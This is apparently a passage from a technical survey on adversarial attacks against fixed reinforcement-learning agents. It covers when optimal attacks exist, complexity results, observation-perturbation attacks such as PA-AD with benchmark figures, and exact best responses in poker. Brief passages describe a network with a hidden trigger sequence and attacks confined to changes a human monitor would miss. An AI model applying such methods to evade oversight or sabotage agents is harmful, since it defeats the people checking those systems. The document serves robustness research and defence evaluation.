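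The same calculation for weaker discounts shows the best attack receding as the discount factor approaches 1:

| Discount factor per look | Best lead to wait for | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 0.938 |
| 0.999 | 5 | 0.991 |
| 1 | none | approaches 1 |

A best attack also exists when the attacker faces a deadline or a fee for each look. With at most five looks, the attacker should use all five and strike the side that most of them favour, which succeeds 94.2% of the time. With a fee of 0.01 per look, the attacker should wait for a lead of three, which earns 0.936 after fees. Such a fee is the standard assumption in the statistical problems that *Optimal Stopping and Applications* traces to Abraham Wald's work on sequential tests in the 1940s.

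An attacker without memory may have no best attack even when an attacker with memory has one. Suppose an attacker has to unlock a gate once, and from then on does one unit of damage in every step it spends away from the lock. It can neither see nor remember whether the gate is open. If it works on the lock with probability p in each step, its long-run average damage is 1 − p for every p above 0, but 0 when p = 0. Any positive p can therefore be improved by choosing a smaller one, so no best p exists. If damage is instead discounted with γ = 0.9, the best choice is p ≈ 0.24. *Geometry of Policy Improvement* (2017) gives the general reason: with finite sets, the discounted return is a continuous function of a memoryless policy, so a best one exists.

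### Continuous actions and observations

With a continuous range of actions, a best attack can fail to exist even in a single step. Suppose the attacker drives d metres behind the victim's car, with d anywhere from 0 to 2. At gaps of 1 metre or less, the victim's safety system takes over and the attack does no harm. At larger gaps, the harm is 2 − d. There is no best attack because, for any gap above 1 metre, a slightly smaller gap that is still above 1 metre does more harm. If the system took over only *below* 1 metre, a gap of exactly 1 metre would be the best attack.

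The set of actions is compact in both versions. The first has no best attack because the harm drops abruptly at the action where it would otherwise be greatest. Such jumps are common, because a victim that takes its highest-scoring action can switch abruptly between actions even when its network's scores vary smoothly.

When information is hidden, a best attack may not exist even if the actions are compact, the penalty for acting is continuous and the victim doesn't move. In a modified hiding game, the attacker gives the victim's surroundings one push of strength a, between 0 and 1, which subtracts a from its return. A perfect sensor then reads +a if the victim is on the right and −a if it is on the left, and the attacker strikes. Any push above zero reveals the victim's position, so the attack earns 1 − a, while no push earns 0.5. The returns again approach 1 but never reach it.

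In this game, the attacker's belief jumps when the push reaches zero. The two readings get closer as the push weakens, but the attacker can still use them to tell the two sides apart perfectly unless the push is exactly zero. Noise removes the jump. If the sensor adds a bell-shaped error with standard deviation 0.1, a very weak push reveals almost nothing, and the best push has strength 0.17 and earns 0.79.

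*Partially Observable Total-Cost Markov Decision Processes with Weakly Continuous Transition Probabilities* (Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zgurovsky, 2014) gives conditions that exclude such cases. The transition probabilities must be *weakly continuous*, meaning a small change in state or action only slightly changes the average of any bounded continuous function of the next state. The observation probabilities must be continuous in *total variation*, which is stricter: a small change can only slightly alter the probability of any set of observations. The perfect sensor violates this second condition because the reading is 0 with probability 1 when a = 0 and with probability 0 for every other push.

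Under these conditions beliefs change continuously, and *Robustness to incorrect priors in partially observed stochastic control* (2018) points out that an optimal policy then exists if the action set is compact and future costs are discounted. It also notes that beliefs may jump if observations are only weakly continuous. *Near Optimal Finite Model POMDP Approximation of Controlled Diffusion with Partial Information* (2026) uses the same pair of conditions when observations depend on the action, as in the pushing game. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a game that violates them may still have a best attack.

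This problem disappears in computer experiments, at least formally. A simulator stores each action and observation with a limited number of digits, so there are finitely many of each, and if there is also a time limit, a best attack exists. In the driving example, it would be the smallest number above 1 that the computer can represent.

### Attacks within ε of the supremum

If an episode's total reward is bounded, then for every ε > 0 some attack earns within ε of the supremum, because the supremum is the least upper bound. Such an attack is called *ε-optimal*. In the free-look game, waiting for a lead of four is ε-optimal for ε = 0.01, and the attacker only has to remember the current lead. Exploitability can still be defined by using the supremum of what responses can earn in place of the best response's value.

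Almost-optimal attacks need only finite memory, even without discounting. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows this for finite POMDPs in which the aim is to reach a target state. Some attack, which may need unlimited memory, has a success probability within ε/2 of the supremum. Almost all of its successes occur within some finite number of steps, so stopping it late enough lowers that probability by at most another ε/2. The proof does not give a way to compute the stopping time.

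With better information, a best attack can exist even without discounting. If 1% of looks showed the victim's position beyond doubt, the attacker could wait for one of those looks and win with probability 1. More generally, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revealing POMDPs* that if each visit to a state has a positive probability of revealing that state to the agent, an optimal policy exists for reaching a target and for a broad class of other goals.

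### From polynomial time to undecidable

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions by how fast the time or memory needed to answer them grows with input length. For attacks, the question is whether any attack on a given victim earns at least K. Adding a victim that never acts and loses whatever the planner gains turns any planning problem into such a question, so hardness results for planning also apply to attacks.

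An attacker who sees everything, including the victim's memory, faces an MDP. If the input lists every state and transition, the attacker can work backwards from the last step and pick the best action in each state. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, this takes about a billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the problem is complete for P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. It is therefore among the hardest problems in that class, and using many parallel processors probably cannot speed it up dramatically.

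When the attacker cannot see the state, it has to plan for every sequence of observations it might receive. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that the finite-horizon problem is then complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory and unlimited time. A program can save memory by exploring the tree of possible futures one branch at a time and storing only the current branch. But this can take too long, because with two actions and two observations the tree has about a million branches after 10 steps and 10³⁰ after 50.

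The tree probably has no shortcut, and a logic puzzle explains why. The puzzle consists of many clauses, such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false". The attacker and a coin take turns setting the variables. The game secretly picks one clause at the start and penalises the attacker if that clause ends up false, so it only tracks the chosen clause, whether it has been satisfied yet, and whose turn it is. Because the attacker doesn't know which clause was picked, it can be sure of avoiding the penalty only with a strategy that satisfies every clause, however the coin lands. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

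The problem is harder still for several attackers who can't share observations. A lone attacker can choose its best action on each branch separately, but a member of a group can't evaluate an action without knowing its partners' whole policies. With two actions, two observations and 10 steps, each attacker has 2¹⁰²³ deterministic policies, or about 10³⁰⁸. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the two-attacker problem is complete for NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution, which may be exponentially long, in exponential time. Allowing longer horizons than theirs can't make the general problem easier.

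The proof works like questioning two suspects in separate rooms. The puzzle is to cover a square board with tiles so that all neighbouring tiles match. Each agent receives one location on the board, bit by bit, and must name the tile that belongs there. The agents lose points if they name different tiles for the same location or clashing tiles for adjacent ones. Since neither knows the other's location, they can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both answer from the same valid tiling of the whole board. A single agent who knew both locations could make up compatible answers without such a tiling. Forty bits are enough to name a location on a board with about a trillion squares, so a short game can test a tiling of that size.

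No algorithm solves every two-attacker problem in polynomial time, because P and NEXP are provably different. For a lone attacker from whom some information is hidden, the same conclusion depends on P ≠ PSPACE, which was unproved when Bernstein and colleagues wrote. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* adds that NEXP-complete problems may in practice take doubly exponential time, such as 2^(2ⁿ).

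If the attacker's problem has no last step, even unlimited computing time may not be enough to tell whether any attack reaches a given return. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that no algorithm can answer this question for every infinite-horizon POMDP, with or without discounting.

Beliefs make this possible because they can store unlimited information. Suppose a hidden switch is initially off, and each press of button 0 or button 1 either leaves it alone or sets it to the button's value (0 for off, 1 for on), with equal probability. After the presses 1, 0, 1, the switch is on with probability 0.625. In binary this is 0.101, and the digits after the point list the presses from latest to earliest. A belief in a game with only a few states can therefore hold as much data as a computer's memory,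 and questions about the game's best policy can encode whether a computer program ever halts, which no algorithm can decide in general.

Discounting still helps a great deal, because an algorithm can approximate the best return to any chosen accuracy by ignoring the distant future. But it can't always determine whether that return reaches a given threshold. If the best return and the threshold are both exactly 0.72, every approximation leaves open the possibility that the return is slightly lower. The approximation may also be slow to compute. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the earlier bound requires 73 steps to get within 0.01, and even two possible observations per step give about 10²² possible observation sequences.

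Without discounting, the best achievable value cannot always be approximated either. Fijalkow and colleagues cite a result that no algorithm can always tell whether the best success probability is above 2/3 or below 1/3. *Finite-Memory Strategies in POMDPs with Long-Run Average Objectives* (2019) reports that approximation is also undecidable for an agent that maximises its average reward per step, even if the agent observes nothing.

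Certain success is easier to recognise than near-certain success. According to Asadi and colleagues, whether some policy reaches a target with probability 1 is decidable in exponential time, but whether policies can get arbitrarily close to 1 is undecidable. To check for certain success, an algorithm only needs to track which states are possible, and a finite game has finitely many sets of states. In the hiding game, both sides remain possible after any number of looks, so certain success is impossible. Near-certain success, by contrast, depends on the exact probabilities.

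Limiting the attacker's memory makes the problem easier only if the limit is fixed. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) notes that questions about success probabilities remain undecidable for attackers with finite memory of any size. By contrast, *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) considers whether an attacker with a small memory can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1. It places this question in NP, so a computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* finds a similar drop in complexity for finite horizons, from PSPACE to a class that combines guessing a policy with counting its successful outcomes. These results are relevant to learned attacks because an attacker's network usually has a fixed size.

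### Neural networks as short descriptions of huge games

The polynomial bound for MDPs assumes that someone has written out every state. A game with 40 on-off switches has about 1.1 trillion states, although its rules may fit on a page. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2000) shows that for some very compact descriptions, no algorithm can compute the best policy in time polynomial in the length of the description.

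A neural network is a compact description of this kind. An LSTM with 128 memory cells and 128 inputs has about 130,000 weights, which take up about half a megabyte. If each cell stores a 32-bit number, the cells alone have 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible settings, or about 10¹²³³. Since this memory is part of the attacker's state, even an attacker who can read it faces an MDP far too large to solve by working backwards through a table.

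A designer can also deliberately hide a weakness in a network. Suppose a victim navigates perfectly unless the attacker's first 100 moves follow a secret sequence of lefts and rights, in which case it freezes. The best attack fits on one line, but an attacker with black-box access would have to search about 10³⁰ sequences. Reading the weights may not help either, because the network could store only a cryptographic hash of the sequence, which is easy to compute from the sequence but, if the hash is secure, infeasible to reverse.

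### What hardness implies for one victim

These results show that no single method is fast, or even correct, on every problem in an infinite family. They don't show that any particular victim is hard to attack. The secret-sequence victim is very hard to beat, but a victim that always throws rock is easy to beat, however large its network. Cipher designers face the same issue, because they need typical instances to be hard, and a proof that some instances are hard doesn't guarantee that.

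Many realistic attack problems have structure that makes them easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies classes of team problems whose difficulty ranges from NEXP down to P. Fijalkow and colleagues consider an agent that sees the state but doesn't know which of several known environments it is in. An attacker facing one of several known versions of a victim is in this position if it can also see the victim's memory. Because the version never changes, the attacker never loses what it has learned about it. Fijalkow and colleagues prove that an algorithm can approximate the best success probability in this setting, even without discounting, though their bound on its running time is triply exponential.

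An attacker doesn't need the best attack, or a guarantee of coming close to it. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) shows that for several kinds of POMDP, polynomial-time algorithms probably or provably can't guarantee a policy within a constant factor of the optimum. But the blocker that Gleave and colleagues trained won its games without anyone having computed a best response to the runner.

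But learning can fall short even on small problems. In *Revelations*, Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) compared an exact algorithm with three standard deep reinforcement learning methods on a version of the tiger problem in which the agent repeatedly learns the true state. Even after moderate tuning, the learned policies did not match the exact one. They were trained for only 10,000 steps, so the comparison is weak evidence of what longer training would achieve.

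Computational hardness is a bigger obstacle for a defender who wants proof of safety than for an attacker. A guarantee that no attack earns more than K has to cover every possible attack, while one successful attack is enough to show that a victim is exploitable.

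## Theory of attackers with limited control

An attacker often can't fully control another player, and may only be able to shift a sensor reading slightly or steer a hijacked robot some of the time. The proof that an optimal attack exists still applies, because it requires only a fixed victim, bounded and discounted rewards, and finitely many options for the attacker at each step. Limits on control give the attacker fewer options or make them less reliable. They also affect the size of the attacker's problem and how hard it is for the victim to defend itself.

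### Falsifying what the victim perceives

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the *state-adversarial MDP*. At each step, the environment is in a state s, the attacker reports a state ŝ from an allowed set B(s), and the victim acts as if ŝ were true. The next state and the reward still depend on s. For a car whose satellite navigation can be off by five metres, B(s) would contain every position within five metres of the true one.

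If the victim's policy π depends only on the latest report, the attacker faces an MDP in which each action is a report:

P(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σ_a π(a | ŝ) T(s′ | s, a).

The attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's reward, averaged over the victim's actions as before, except that the report now determines the probability of each action. As in the earlier proof, each state has a single report that does the most harm in the long run.

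Zhang, Chen and colleagues used this result to build an attack in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021). Because the attacker's problem is an MDP, any reinforcement learning algorithm can be used to train the attacker. Their attacker is a neural network that takes the true state as input and outputs a change to each number in the observation. The program then clips each change to the allowed size. The attack doesn't use the victim's weights, but it must be able to overwrite the victim's observations.

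They compared the learned attack with older attacks on four simulated robots. The four-legged Ant earned an average reward of 5,687 without an attack and 5,261 under random noise. An attack that uses the gradients of the victim's value estimates reduced its reward to 4,934, and one that changes the victim's action as much as possible reduced it to 1,759. The strongest older attack, Robust Sarsa, trains a separate value estimate to attack with and reduced the reward to 268. Under the learned attack, the Ant moved backwards and scored −872. The older attacks choose each false observation separately, whereas a learned attacker can accept a small drop in the victim's reward now to cause a larger one later.

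The learned attack's advantage was smaller on a one-legged Hopper that had been through robustness training. The Hopper's average return was 1,076 under the learned attack and 1,130 under Robust Sarsa, a negligible difference given that returns under the learned attack had a standard deviation of 791.

### Why the victim's problem is harder

Now suppose the attacker is fixed and the victim can learn. The victim sees only the reports, so the attacker's rule for choosing them acts like a faulty sensor, and the 2021 paper proves that the victim faces a POMDP. The two sides differ because the attacker sees the true state and the victim doesn't. If an opponent merely acts in a shared, fully visible environment, fixing that opponent leaves the victim with an MDP.

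A small grid world illustrates this. The attacker may report any cell next to the victim's true one, and a victim following the shortest safe path repeatedly walks into a trap. Zhang and colleagues held the attacker fixed and used a POMDP solver to find a victim policy with eight memory nodes that earns almost the full reward. However, that policy is a response to one particular attacker, and a new attacker could train against it.

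A victim that wants to be ready for every attacker may have no optimal policy at all. The 2020 paper proves this with a game of three rooms, where the victim can stay or move on to the next room (from room 3 it returns to room 1). Moving earns 1 in room 1, staying earns 1 in rooms 2 and 3, and everything else earns 0. The attacker may report any room, and γ = 0.99. (The paper's list of transitions contains misprints, but its values fit this version.) The table gives the return under the best attack, with the last row added here:

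| Victim's policy | Start in room 1 | Start in room 2 | Start in room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for true reports | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Toss a coin each step | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move once, then always stay | 100 | 99 | 0 |

An optimal policy does at least as well as every other policy from every starting state. An ordinary finite MDP always has one, but the memoryless victim in this example does not. It can earn 100 from rooms 2 and 3 only by always staying, and always staying earns nothing from room 1, where a coin toss would earn 50.

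Memory doesn't help in this game. Suppose the attacker always reports room 1. The victim's first action then can't depend on which room it is in, but it must move first to earn 100 from room 1 and stay first to earn 100 from room 2. No policy can therefore earn 100 from both rooms, and the table already has a policy that earns it from each one separately.

If the probabilities of starting in each room are known, some memoryless policy still has the highest worst-case average, because that average is a continuous function of three probabilities. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) also describes a restriction that makes some policy optimal from every state. Under this restriction, no allowed report may change which action is best, so the best policy for true reports chooses the right action even when the report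 is false. The three-room game violates the restriction because a report of "room 2" in room 1 changes the best action from moving to staying.

### Choosing the victim's action before the false report

When the victim plays an Atari game, the attacker's false report is an image, so the attacker has to choose thousands of pixel values at every step, even though the victim has at most 18 actions. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) point out that a false report affects the outcome only through the victim's action probabilities.

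The PA-AD attack therefore has two parts. A *director* learns which way to shift the victim's action probabilities, for example away from braking and towards accelerating. An *actor*, which doesn't learn, then searches for the allowed report that shifts the probabilities furthest in that direction.

With later play held fixed, the victim's expected return is an average of the values of its actions, weighted by their probabilities. If moving 0.1 of the probability from braking to accelerating lowers that return by 1 point, moving 0.3 lowers it by 3. So when shifting probability in some direction helps the attacker, shifting it as far as possible helps most.

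Sun and colleagues prove that in finite MDPs, an optimal director paired with such an actor produces an optimal attack if the actor solves its search exactly, which requires the attacker to know the victim's network. In practice the actor's search is approximate, so even an optimal director finds only the strongest attack that this actor can carry out.

On the simulated robots, the director names a target action and the actor looks for the report that brings the victim's action closest to it. The table shows the average return of the same ordinarily trained victims:

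| Robot | Numbers per observation | No attack | Robust Sarsa | Learned reports | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

PA-AD's largest gain was on Ant, which has by far the largest observations. On HalfCheetah it did less harm than the older learned attack, so it can't have been optimal there, even if the theorem holds for the exact version.

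The gap was wider on Atari. In Pong, a victim that scored the maximum of 21 still scored 20 against learned reports but fell to −21, the minimum, under PA-AD with the same amount of training. The attack changed each pixel by at most 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1. One brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image is roughly twenty times larger, about 0.0039. Altering the picture on a screen wouldn't be precise enough, so this attacker would have to change numbers inside the victim's software.

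Both groups also used their attacks to train victims. Zhang and colleagues' method, *alternating training with learned adversaries* (ATLA), updates the attacker and the victim in turn. Their most robust Ant had an LSTM memory and a penalty on abrupt changes in its actions, and it earned a reward of 3,765 under the worst attack they tried. PA-AD cut this to 220. An Ant that Sun and colleagues trained against PA-AD kept 2,986. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that older defences also failed once stronger attacks appeared.

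### Four points of interference in each time step

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, cover several kinds of interference at once by splitting each time step into four sub-steps:

| Sub-step | What the attacker knows | What it may change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | state | the state itself |
| 2 | state, observation | the victim's observation |
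| 3 | state, observation, action | the action that reaches the environment |
| 4 | state, observation, action, reward | the reward the victim receives |

At each sub-step, the attacker can choose only from a set of allowed changes, such as those a human monitor wouldn't notice. If the set for a sub-step allows no change, the attacker can't interfere there. In attacks on perception alone, the attacker can interfere only at sub-step 2.

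The attacker's problem is again an MDP, which McMahan and colleagues call the *meta-MDP*. Its states are the possible entries in the middle column, including any changes the attacker has already made. For a game with 100 states, 10 observations, 5 actions and 3 possible rewards, the meta-MDP has 100 + 1,000 + 5,000 + 15,000 = 21,100 states. The attacker can discard the record at the end of each time step because the victim reacts only to its latest observation.

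Four sub-steps should discount rewards as much as one original step, so the discount factor becomes γ^(1/4). For γ = 0.9 this is about 0.974, and 0.974 multiplied by itself four times gives 0.9 again. Proposition 1 states that the best return in the meta-MDP is the most that any attack can earn, and that any optimal deterministic policy for the meta-MDP is an optimal attack. (Strictly, the first reward arrives three sub-steps after the start, so the two returns differ by a constant factor of γ^(3/4), which makes no difference to which attack is best.)

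The meta-MDP is only polynomially larger than the original problem, so an attacker can compute an optimal attack in polynomial time if the set of rewards is finite or the reward channel is closed. If the victim has memory, the meta-MDP must also include the remembered history. The time is then polynomial in the size of a full table of the victim's policy, which can be enormous.

The speed also depends on the attacker seeing the whole interaction, including the true state. An attacker who has hacked a car's camera may see only the camera image, and would then have to solve a POMDP, which is PSPACE-hard, as described earlier.

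The victim has to choose its policy before the attacker responds. McMahan and colleagues prove that computing even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP), even if both sides are memoryless. The difficulty comes from false observations, because responding to even a single known attacker means solving a POMDP. If the victim sees the true state and the attacker's only aim is to minimise the victim's reward, the victim can compute an optimal defence in polynomial time. Attack is therefore easier than defence mostly because the attacker sees the true state and the victim doesn't.

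They illustrate this on a 10 × 10 grid with a limit of 20 steps. Without an attack, the victim reaches the far corner after 18 moves and earns 1 for that step and each of the two after it, so its return is 3. Each entry into lava subtracts 20 from the return. The attacker can act only in two unguarded areas near the edges. Optimal false observations reduce the return to −100, and optimal changes to the victim's actions reduce it to −160. The computed defence takes a path between the two areas and still earns 3, but this works only because the victim knows where the attacker can act.

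### Control for part of the time

Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, return to an attacker who acts through another player, but one it only partly controls. At each step the player follows the attacker's policy μ with probability ε and its normal policy β otherwise:

α(a | s) = (1 − ε) β(a | s) + ε μ(a | s).

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a related single-agent model in which, with a fixed probability, the attacker replaces the victim's action. In both models, the reduction to an MDP requires just one additional average, over whether the attacker has control in the current step. At ε = 1 the attacker has full control, as in Gleave and colleagues' experiments.

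Liu and colleagues prove that if each reward lies between 0 and 1, the attack can lower the victim's return by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². This bound is weak, since at γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05 it equals 10, the largest return the victim could have had. It is uninformative at the budgets they use in their robot experiments, which range from 0.2 to 1. They acknowledge that it may be loose when γ is close to 1.

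A tighter bound follows from asking when the attacker first gains control. Until then, the game proceeds exactly as it would without an attack. The chance that the attacker has had control at least once by step t (counting from 0) is 1 − (1 − ε)^(t+1), and the expected loss at that step can't be larger than this chance. Adding up the discounted losses gives a limit of

ε / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)].

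At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, this bound is about 3.4 out of a possible 10. No smaller bound holds in general, because a victim that earns 1 per step until the first hostile move and nothing afterwards loses exactly this amount. At γ = 0.99, an attacker with the same 5% control can take away 84 out of a possible 100. Limiting the attacker's control therefore protects the victim much less in long games, especially when the damage from one hostile move can't be undone.

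Limited control can also make an attack harder to spot. In RoboSumo, where simulated robots wrestle, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker with 20% control changed the distribution of the victim's observations much less than an attacker with full control that won equally often.

### A defence in which the attacker learns faster

Liu and colleagues measure a victim's weakness by its *one-sided exploitability*, the negative of its return under the best attack. Unlike the exploitability defined earlier, this measure doesn't subtract the game's value. If the victim and the attacker train at similar speeds, training may never converge, for the same reason that self-play can cycle in rock-paper-scissors.

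The proposed remedy is to make the attacker learn much faster than the victim. In the exact version, the attacker computes a best response in every round, and the victim then takes one small step towards a higher return against it, so the victim is always responding to something close to its current worst case. In the version that needs less computation, both sides take small steps, but the attacker's are far larger. For an error of δ, the theorem uses step sizes proportional to δ⁸ for the victim and δ⁴ for the attacker, so at δ = 0.1 the attacker's steps are about 10,000 times larger, apart from constant factors.

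With these settings, the victim's exploitability, averaged over training, comes within δ of the lowest possible value after a polynomial number of rounds. Because the guarantee covers this average and not the final policy, the algorithm outputs a policy chosen at random from the whole run. The proof requires a separate probability for every state and action, which excludes neural networks. It also requires a starting distribution from which the important parts of the game are not too hard to reach.

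This doesn't contradict the NP-hardness result, because the victim here sees the true state and the attacker can't falsify it.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in Kuhn poker, a toy game with hidden cards that the theorem doesn't cover, and found lower exploitability than with equal learning speeds. A tree search can find the exact best attack in a game this small, so the measured exploitability is the true worst case. In RoboSumo, they could only train new attackers against the finished victims. Those attackers did worse against victims from the two-speed method than against victims from self-play or equal-speed training, but other attackers might have done better.

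### Learned attacks as tests of robustness

Researchers now use these attacks mainly to evaluate defences, and often run several because none is reliably the strongest. Li, Lv and colleagues run six and report the lowest return. Their ordinarily trained Hopper earned 79 under learned reports and 823 under PA-AD, but PA-AD was the stronger attack on the Ant, which earned −3,107 under it and −1,398 under learned reports. In their tests, training a HalfCheetah against the strongest attacker raised its lowest return under attack from −213 to 1,079, but reduced its return without an attack from 5,048 to 1,412.

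Testing a victim agent only with weak attacks can make it look more robust than it is. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) attacked an ordinary agent that had to reach a goal on a continuous map. A standard ten-step gradient attack lowered its average return only from 4.08 to 4.06, while an attacker trained against that agent lowered it to −18.12.

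In their experiments on a 5 × 5 grid, as in the copycat game, leaving the victim's memory out of the attacker's state made the attack much weaker. One defence keeps track of every cell the victim could be in, given what it has seen and done, and picks the action with the best worst case over those cells. Its return averaged −159 against attackers that saw only the true cell, and −435 against attackers that could also see the victim's list of possible cells.

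Venkatesh and colleagues then scored each victim by its lowest return under 21 learned attackers and under no attack. Of the 500 victims with this defence, 268 did worse with no attack than under any of the 21 attackers. The defence is so cautious that the victim often wanders until time runs out even when every observation is true, and its return without an attack averaged −687, lower than against either kind of attacker. Every attacker could report the true cell, so an optimal one would have done at least as much harm as no attack. The attackers had trained on three other copies of the defence, which may explain part of the shortfall, but the result shows that a learned attack can be far from optimal.

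Work on certification, such as *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), proves a lower bound on the victim's worst-case performance under the allowed perturbations.

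## Exact and search-based measurements of the best attack

In some games a computer can find the exact best response to a fixed player, so researchers can measure how far other attacks fall short of it.

Kuhn poker is small enough to solve by hand. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip into the pot and get one card. The first player passes or bets one more chip. After a bet, the second player calls (matches the bet) or folds (gives up the pot). After a pass, the second player passes or bets. If the second player bets, the first player calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

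Suppose the victim moves first. It always bets with a king, always passes with a queen, and bets half the time with a jack. If it passes and the attacker bets, it folds a jack and calls half the time with a queen.

The calculation first goes down the tree of possible games and records the victim's *reach probabilities*, which are how likely the victim is to reach each point with each card. If the attacker holds a queen and the victim bets, the victim has a jack or a king. The victim bets with a jack only half the time and always with a king, so the jack gets weight 0.5 and the king weight 1.

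The calculation then works back up from the ends of the games. At each *information set*, a group of situations that the deciding player can't tell apart, it picks the action with the highest total weighted payoff across the victim's possible cards. If the attacker holds the queen, calling wins 2 chips at weight 0.5 and loses 2 at weight 1, for a total of −1. Folding loses the attacker's first chip either way, for a total of −1.5. The attacker should therefore call, although it will lose two times out of three.

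The table gives the totals for all six information sets, in chips over the six possible deals:

| Attacker's card | Victim's move | Victim's possible cards and weights | Pass or fold | Bet or call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King | bet | jack 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| King | pass | jack 0.5, queen 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Queen | bet | jack 0.5, king 1 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Queen | pass | jack 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Jack | bet | king 1 | −1 | −2 |
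| Jack | pass | queen 1 | −1 | −0.5 |

The best entries in the six rows add up to 1, so the best response earns 1/6 of a chip per hand, or 0.167. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) gives the equilibrium strategies and the value of the game to the second player, which is 1/18, or 0.056. The victim's exploitability in this seat is the difference, 0.111.

### What a weaker attack can prove

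Now suppose the attacker makes the mistake of never bluffing with a jack. It earns 0.083 per hand, which proves an exploitability of at least 0.028, a quarter of the true figure. If it also folds its queens to every bet, it earns nothing on average. That is below the value of the game, so its results show no weakness in the victim, even though the victim hasn't changed.

Any learned attack's average winnings minus the value of the game likewise give only a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling error, so a failed attack doesn't show that the victim is safe. Lower bounds also can't show which of two victims is safer, because the one that looks safer may just have faced a worse attacker.

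### Exact attacks on limit hold'em

The exact method visits every state of the game, which is too slow for poker as people play it. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes, has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states. At three billion states per second, one pass would take about ten years. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, cut the time to 76 days of processor time without approximation.

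Johanson and colleagues' main idea was to walk through a smaller tree that contains only what both players can see, namely the bets and the shared cards. At each point, a player may hold any of up to 1,326 two-card hands. The victim can't see the attacker's hand, so the victim's action probabilities are the same whichever hand the attacker holds. The program can look them up once and use them for all the attacker's hands. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.

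Sorting the hands by strength also avoids comparing every pair of hands at each showdown, which makes the evaluation 7.7 times faster. Wherever the victim treats suits as interchangeable, the calculation can too, which shrinks the tree by a factor of 21.5. The remaining work splits into 24,570 independent pieces, which 72 processors can finish in just over a day.

Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of two forced bets. A player who folds every hand loses 1,000 in one seat and 500 in the other, or 750 on average. Johanson and colleagues computed best responses to seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, and the programs lost between 135 and 422 to them. All seven therefore lost much less than a player who always folds, but much more than the 50 or so that a strong professional aims to win.

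Match results were a poor guide to exploitability. The top-ranked program, Rockhopper, was exploitable for 300, while a program that lost to it by only 3 per hand was exploitable for 135. More computation didn't always reduce exploitability. The developers had solved simplified versions of the game that treat similar hands as identical. As the solver ran longer, exploitability kept falling in the simplified game, but in the full game it fell at first and then slowly rose.

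An exact best response also requires complete knowledge of the victim's strategy. Johanson and colleagues doubt that an opponent without this knowledge could win the full 135.

### Local Best Response in no-limit hold'em

No-limit hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet, has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so computing an exact best response is infeasible. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) instead measures how much a reasonably good attack wins. The attack, *Local Best Response* (LBR), tracks the probability of each hand the victim might hold and updates it after every action. It then picks the action with the highest expected winnings, assuming nobody will bet again.

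Suppose the pot holds 10 chips and LBR's hand would win 62% of the time. Checking (passing without a bet) is worth 6.2 chips. If LBR bets 10, the victim folds 40% of the time, and LBR wins half the time against the hands that remain. Betting is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10) = 7 chips, so LBR bets.

Lisý and Bowling ran LBR against four competition programs. The table shows its winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

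| Program | 56 bet sizes in every round | 56 bet sizes, but only in the last two rounds | Best setting tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 619 | 5,062 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 574 | 4,675 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 763 | 3,763 | 4,020 |
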